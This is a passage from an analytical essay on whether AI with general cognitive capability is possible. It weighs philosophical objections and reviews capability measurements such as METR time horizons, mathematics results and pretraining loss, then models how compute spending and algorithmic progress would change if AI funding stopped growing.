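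*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Each round of training changes a model's weights, which creates a new finite system with its own undecidable statement, so no amount of further training eliminates them all. Even if this is right, it has little to do with the work people do, because a machine only needs to match competent humans, who also leave many statements undecided.

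### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI when most AI programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He argued that human skill doesn't work that way. A good driver doesn't consult a list of rules, and a chess master sees at once which few moves are worth considering. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in a world that already matters to them, and that no programmer could write all of that down.

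Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he had in mind. But Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's position is compatible with the brain being a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, for example through a neural network. Today's models are neural networks, so they don't depend on hand-written rules. Jerry Fodor's related worry was that a reasoner has to work out which of its countless beliefs are relevant to the question at hand, a problem that is computationally intractable in general. But Guerzhoy observes that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. A machine could get by with the same kind of imperfect guesswork.

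The part of the objection about the body is harder to dismiss, because some mental work may depend on a feel for objects, places and other people that text conveys badly. A nurse deciding whether a patient looks worse than yesterday is doing mental work. If machines need bodies to acquire this kind of judgement, general cognitive capability would require robotics, which would make it slower and more expensive to reach. But people can build robots, so the objection doesn't show that such machines are impossible.

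### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. As Rapaport reconstructs the argument, they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. They describe the brain as a complex system whose behaviour depends on far more of its history than the last step or two, and about which averages over space and time lose information. In their view, mathematics can't produce models that reliably predict such systems, because even a good approximation diverges from reality exponentially fast. They therefore consider AGI impossible in much the same way as a perpetual motion machine.

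Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith show only that no known mathematics predicts complex systems exactly, while their conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. They compare this with the halting problem, for which it has been proven that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they give no such proof for complex systems, relying instead on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't come. Rapaport also notes that Thurner and colleagues, specialists in complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that they are beyond understanding.

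Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is a much lower standard than mathematical certainty. People act on partial models of the world, and he suggests that they have to, since anyone who paid attention to everything would be unable to act.

Exponential drift also does not necessarily make an emulation less capable. A weather model's forecast diverges from the actual weather within a couple of weeks, but the model still produces plausible fronts and storms. Similarly, an emulation of a particular accountant might diverge from her within a second of being switched on. It would be useless for predicting what she will say at lunch, but it could still be a good accountant, just as she would be if her morning had gone slightly differently.

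Landgrebe and Smith also held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models have made that claim look rash, although they still fail in some conversations and so don't meet the standard of "any". A model calculates its next word from thousands of earlier ones, so dependence on the distant past is not in itself an obstacle.

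### Whether learning from people is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be computation and that a human-like program may therefore exist, but argue that no one could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They offer a proof, which they call the Ingenia Theorem.

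The engineer gets a very generous deal. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

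Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in at most n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but the same limit applies to how fast her chance of success may shrink.

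Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this tractably, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They show that a tractable method for the engineer's problem would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives strings of digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. With a tractable method for the engineer's problem, the solver could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on new ones, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance and "coin toss" if it didn't.

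Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They say the same about single abilities such as language and reasoning. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and argue that careful tests will show they are not human-like.

The proof may be mathematically sound, but it addresses a different problem. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof starts with the distribution of human behaviour, then substitutes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. It therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists already knew this, because cryptographers design functions that nobody can work out from examples. Human behaviour is far more orderly than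 that, as in records of human chess games, which follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Every step works as well as it did before, and it would follow that machines can't learn to label those photographs, which they had learned to do by 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

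Defenders of the theorem could answer that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that people who work through an algorithm on paper write down the intermediate steps, and examples that include those steps are much easier to learn from. It is also unclear whether people in practice carry out arbitrary algorithms or only a modest number of known ones. He adds that a learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit its subject, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet did. He concludes only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned. The journal that published the theorem has since published his reply.

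Language models predict what people write vastly better than chance, which is also awkward for the theorem's supporters. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that success on simple situations won't carry over to complex ones. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't establish how large n must be before this failure begins, or whether human life ever gets that complex.

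In a 2026 paper, Guerzhoy tests whether the same reasoning would also rule out human brains by applying it to the Earth. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then a physical process on this planet either did something exponentially unlikely or had a fast solution that most computer scientists believe doesn't exist. He finds the second easier to accept. That is a strange conclusion, and the simpler explanation is that producing such creatures isn't intractable.

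Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution didn't have to imitate an existing mind, as an engineer building a human-like one does. It produced some kind of intelligent animal, and we call the result human-like because it is us. This difference is real, but it doesn't help their case much if the question is general cognitive capability, because a machine can do a person's work without behaving like a person. Post-training already rewards correct answers, whether or not a human would have reached them in the same way.

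Children are a harder case for the theorem because they do learn from samples of other people's behaviour, and they acquire human-like behaviour within about 20 years. If they can do this because they are born with the right tendencies, then such tendencies make the problem tractable, and the remaining task is to find some that work in a machine. That may be very difficult, but the theorem doesn't show how difficult, because it covers learning in general and not the learning of human behaviour.

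### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is probably the most famous argument against AI. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. Chinese speakers pass written questions through a slot, and the man uses the rules to pass back shapes that are excellent answers, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running a program needn't understand anything either. People often cite the argument as though it showed that machines can't think well enough to do human work, but it assumes that the room's answers are excellent.

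Searle's story assumes that the machine's answers are good. If he is right, a machine could answer every question as well as a native speaker and still understand nothing, but this doesn't limit what the machine can do. Neither does Ned Block's 1981 argument that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Chalmers thinks both men are wrong about the mind, but he sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

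A machine's lack of understanding matters here only if it causes mistakes in the machine's work, though it matters for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the machine off. Searle accepted that the brain is a machine, but he denied that running the right program is enough to make a mind.

### Possibility without a date

None of these objections gives a good reason to think that machines with general cognitive capability are impossible. Anyone who rules them out has to hold that something in human thinking lies beyond any device people could build, and there is little evidence for that. The cost premise is less secure. Carlsmith's estimates make it likely that people could afford to run such a machine, but the cost of finding out what to run is unknown, and for brain emulation the known costs alone are still far too high.

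The argument from the brain can't be used to predict when a machine will match the human mind. It would have been nearly as good in 1960, when no computer came close to a brain's speed, and it would remain good if the next breakthrough took 200 years. It also gives no reason to favour language models over other approaches. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can do what a human mind does, but it differs from a language model in many ways, any of which might matter.

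For the claim about a bust, this makes the first of Piper's five premises stronger than the others. If its probability rises from 90% to 99% and the other four stay at 90%, the chance that all five hold rises from about 59% to about 65%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people will find a method and keep funding the search.

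## What AI systems have learned to do since 2019

The main evidence that people already have a workable method, or the beginnings of one, is what AI systems have learned to do since 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story fluently for several paragraphs, but it often lost track of what it was describing. OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and in its best-known sample, a report on unicorns in the Andes, the unicorns have four horns. When tested on questions that people had typed into Google, it answered about 4% correctly. It couldn't reliably follow an instruction or write a useful program.

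By late 2026, models that still produce text one piece at a time were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. The gap between GPT-2 and these models is hard to measure because any test on which GPT-2 could score at all is far too easy for a recent model.

### From two seconds to a working week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

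METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, a person takes around 45 minutes to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, and about four hours to train an image model that resists attempts to fool it. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, using a geometric mean so that a few very slow attempts don't dominate. The blog post *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that in the original study, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours,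 while the models had no time limit.

Each model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P is the model's chance of success, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80%.

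A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon has about an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

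| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
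| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8½ to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR had originally put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at just over 50 minutes and o3 at about an hour and a half. The revision left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged at about 196 days, equivalent to about 3.6-fold growth a year. From 2023 onwards, horizons doubled about every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older tasks, which is about sevenfold growth a year. From 2024 onwards, they doubled about every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

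METR warned that part of this apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the revision, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The increase from two seconds to 40 hours since GPT-2 is about 16 doublings, or one roughly every 170 days.

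The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks of that length. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left five to show how much better the next model was. METR now marks any figure above 16 hours on the January set as unreliable. The November update added far longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too. The choice of tasks may also explain why Huxiu reported a 50% horizon of only about 12 hours for Astra in September.

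*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The check did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

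Equal increases in human time also aren't equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet look more impressive than it was. It doesn't explain the later gains, because the horizon grew another twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beyond the range where progress was easier.

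### Paid projects and open problems

METR's series is mostly about software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that covers a much wider range of work and, unlike most tests, consists of paid jobs. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges then decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's from a client's point of view.

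The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is a large gain in 13 months, and it is harder to dismiss than a gain on programming puzzles because no computer marks the work. But Astra scored only about 21% in the same table, even though it can complete week-long software tasks about half the time and many of the freelance jobs took a person a day or two.

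AI has made its most striking gains in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

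The proof is one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of patient searching.

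OpenAI's record gives a better idea of the success rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, in October the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. So the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten. Human mathematicians would probably have done far worse in the same time, since nobody had solved these problems before. Two of the most famous, P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still open in late November.

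### How well models predict text

The measures so far test finished products. Pretraining loss is a more basic measure, taken before any post-training, of how well a model predicts text it has never seen. At each point in the text, the tester looks up the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, so it is lower when the model gives those pieces higher probabilities.

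OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found a sharp bend in February 2026. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before the bend, and fell by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

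Cotra and Denain's finding concerns one company's models and one kind of text, and the bend may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, and that Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the bend reflects delayed gains arriving together, and the new rate may not last.

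Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad measure of capability.

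The best-known broad measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. Epoch estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. The index does not depend on any single test, but it covers only work that somebody has made into a test.

The index has also sped up, though less dramatically. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024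 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of this acceleration. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If so, each company has sped up only once, which is much less alarming than a rate that doubles every year or two.

Neither this index nor a similar one that METR uses shows the sevenfold jump in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible reason in December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and this could hide an improvement in raw prediction. That is still a hypothesis, and the doubling is a safer guide to overall progress than the sevenfold jump.

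### Where the systems are still weak

Models are still poor at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

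METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving.

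Learning from experience is harder to measure because most tests deliberately leave it out. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who has spent years on a project could often do the same work much faster. Astra scored much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that saved notes can replace a good deal of memory within one short task. No one has tested whether they can replace ten years of experience in a job.

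AI systems' visual perception and spatial reasoning have lagged well behind their ability with text. In December 2025, one of the main researchers behind METR's original study reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software or mathematics, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Physical work doesn't count towards general cognitive capability, but an architect's or a radiologist's spatial judgement does. These numbers are a year old and probably too pessimistic now, since newer models do acceptable work on many more of the Remote Labor Index's projects, some of which are heavily visual.

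Ordinary users are most likely to notice the gap on long, unsupervised projects. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be for their models to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

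That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived his longer figures from scores on Epoch's index; METR didn't measure them. Huxiu's 70 minutes for Astra at 80% is only about four times the OpenAI figure and eight times the Google one. Employees also sometimes ask for things that can't be done, an objection that Naam discusses. But even a fourfold gap would be large, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

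### From many tasks to all tasks

The kinds of task that AI has mastered so far are not a fair sample of all tasks. This weakens the inference many people draw from these gains, that AI will eventually do everything because it has quickly mastered one kind of task after another.

METR's tasks, like those in most AI tests, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and Understanding AI points out that much human work is none of these. METR's original study rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test exercise. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Reinforcement learning makes the bias toward easily scored tasks worse, because it needs a score to reward, and tasks that a computer can mark are therefore convenient for training as well as testing. AI should improve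 fastest on the kinds of work that the tests measure.

The choice of difficulty adds to this. The METR author says that most people who build tests, himself included, choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If they choose well, scores will climb steeply regardless of whether models are improving at harder work. They seldom include tasks that look hopeless, because zeros for every model would provide no useful information.

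AI progress clearly extends beyond work that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends when it applied its method to other fields, although the absolute time horizons differed enormously. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which has no automatic marking, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Progress seems to spread to such work more slowly, but no record is long enough to show how much more slowly.

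A model can also score well by remembering, if test questions or their answers get into its training data. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Such leaks are a good reason to distrust public tests, and METR keeps some of its tasks private because of them. But leaks can't explain the results in mathematics, because there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the training data to include.

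Most jobs also demand success far more than half the time. The METR author notes that some tasks aren't worth handing over unless the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. If Astra's horizon is 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, b is about 0.6, and METR's curve predicts 99% success only on tasks of about 20 seconds or less. This estimate is too rough to take literally. METR would need roughly 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon, and a curve fitted to the middle of the range can be badly wrong at the end.

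METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. If that is right, low reliability is a temporary barrier. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Astra's 80% horizon would take about a year to reach 12 hours, and its 99% horizon would take more than three years if the curve kept its shape. The assumption is optimistic, because the last few failures may come from rare situations that have little to do with task length.

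Even a perfect measurement of past growth wouldn't show how long the trend will last, because exponential growth looks the same at first as an S-shaped curve that later levels off. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve but decided against it because horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. That decision is statistically sensible, but the data still can't rule out a ceiling. Anyone who expects the trend to continue needs a reason to think that whatever drives it will continue too, and money has driven much of the growth so far.

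Time horizon may also become a less useful measure as it grows. Cotra argues that few tasks are truly a year long. Fixing one bug can't easily be split among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, which human teams routinely divide up. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going by dividing it among themselves and keeping careful records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it worked for a large class of software projects, that would already remove much of the obstacle to long projects. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's newer ways of measuring progress may not use human hours, so METR may not be able to tell from time horizons alone whether this approach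 works.

The most persuasive reply to sceptics is that AI has since done some of the things on earlier lists of what it couldn't do. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities on the Hendrycks scale, and two years later GPT-5 scored above zero on three of them. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would still be unable to do five things in 2029. One was converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI now does this on a scale that no human team could match, although nobody has shown that it can handle every proof in the literature. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the coffee result suggests that Marcus is still fairly likely to be right about that.

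Even forecasters who expected rapid progress have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours. By March, she expected more than 100 hours by December. METR reported a horizon of one working week for Astra, well above her first guess and well below her second, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

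These lists are biased, because the items AI has since learned to do were mostly ones that somebody managed to turn into a test and then into training. GPT-5 still scored zero on storing memories, and research judgement has hardly improved by the few measures available. The lists are good evidence against the claim that a particular, checkable task is beyond AI, but weaker evidence about work where success takes years to show, because there have been so few trials of it.

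People acquire judgement from very little feedback. A scientist may choose only a few dozen research projects in her life and learn the results of some of them years later. Nothing in the record since 2019 suggests that a machine couldn't also learn from such sparse feedback. But today's models needed vast numbers of scored attempts to get good at programming and mathematics. If they need nearly as many to learn which research is worth doing, the world doesn't produce enough finished projects to train them, and they would need a method that works with fewer examples.

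## How money turns into capability

AI companies turn money into progress mostly by buying compute. Some of that compute goes into the final training runs that produce the models they release, but most goes into experiments. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher typically trains one small model with the change and one without it, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the change seems to help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Other researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies.

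The rest of the money goes mainly to people and data. By one 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The data used to be mostly text from the web, but companies now also need training environments. These are simulated tasks, such as repairing a broken program, in which a computer scores each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on companies' spending on data of any kind.

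Money leads to better algorithms indirectly, by paying for researchers' salaries and the experiments they use to test ideas. Researchers combine algorithms and compute in a single measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a company's new training run uses four times as many operations as its last one, and its researchers have found a method that gets the same result with a third of the operations. The new run's effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times that of the last run.

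### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can't grow faster than the chip supply forever, so its growth would probably have to slow eventually even if investment continued.

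Compute grows because each dollar buys more operations and companies spend more. If operations per dollar improve about 1.5-fold a year, the hardware rate in *From AGI to ASI*, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, then spending on each leading model must be growing about threefold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.5). This inferred rate agrees fairly well with company accounts. Total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

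Because these rates multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.50, of which cheaper chips contribute 0.41 and bigger budgets 1.10. So cheaper chips account for roughly 27% of the growth in compute, and bigger budgets for 73%.

Now suppose that spending stops growing but doesn't fall. Compute still grows, but only 1.5-fold a year. The pace ratio, r, is the speed of AI progress during a bust divided by its speed before. If progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute, then:

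r = ln 1.5 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.27

At that pace, a year's worth of progress would take about 3.7 years. This estimate depends heavily on how fast chips are assumed to improve. If operations per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, r would be 0.17, and if they improved 1.7-fold, it would be 0.35. A bust could raise r, because a glut of unused chips would make computing cheaper to rent, or lower it, because chipmakers with fewer customers might spend less on designing the next generation.

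The slowdown would also take a few years to arrive in full, because companies would keep using the chips they already had. Suppose the industry's spending on chips stopped growing after years in which the computing power it bought had risen 2.5-fold annually. If no chips wore out, total capacity would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with annual growth gradually approaching 1.5-fold.

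The assumption that progress slows in proportion to compute comes from Whitfill and colleagues. They start from two equations:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

growth of algorithms = m × growth of experimental compute

Here k and m are constants, and growth means growth in the logarithm. If growth in both kinds of compute slows by the same proportion, growth in the time horizon also slows by that proportion.

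To test whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose makers used nearly the same methods at every size. They estimated k at about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute, with no change in method, made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, although it flattened a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are weak evidence for a law. Their second equation is more doubtful, because it makes algorithmic progress depend entirely on compute for experiments.

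### Whether better methods would keep coming

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate without extra money, a bust would do much less damage. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from additional compute alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Using this approach, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training fell by two-thirds each year.

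With threefold algorithmic progress and 4.5-fold growth in compute, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. If spending were flat but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, as fast as compute alone grew during the boom. In that case r would be ln 4.5 / ln 13.5, or about 0.58.

The threefold figure is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold for all stages of training together, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. Ho's own 2026 estimate for all stages is tenfold. Researchers also have poor data on the compute used to train models released since 2024, so they can't easily tell whether a model's performance comes from a new method or a very large training run.

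Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. Much of the apparent progress in methods therefore helps only companies with a great deal of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this to show why it matters. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, both in arbitrary units. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme version, capability depends on min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 1,000. On the usual assumption, the product rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000. In the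 extreme version, it rises only tenfold, to 10,000, because raising A above 100 adds nothing without more compute.

Real algorithms surely fall between these cases. As a rough guide, suppose flat spending reduced algorithmic progress from Gundlach's rate for large models to the rate for small ones. Growth in effective compute would fall from 4.5 × 2.5 = 11.25-fold a year to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold, which gives an r of about 0.34.

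But companies looked for methods that would work well at large scale because they expected to have far more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a good reason to look for methods that make small training runs go further, as university researchers already do. Small-scale progress can be fast when people aim for it. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Still, much of this work drew on ideas from the boom, and changing direction would take time.

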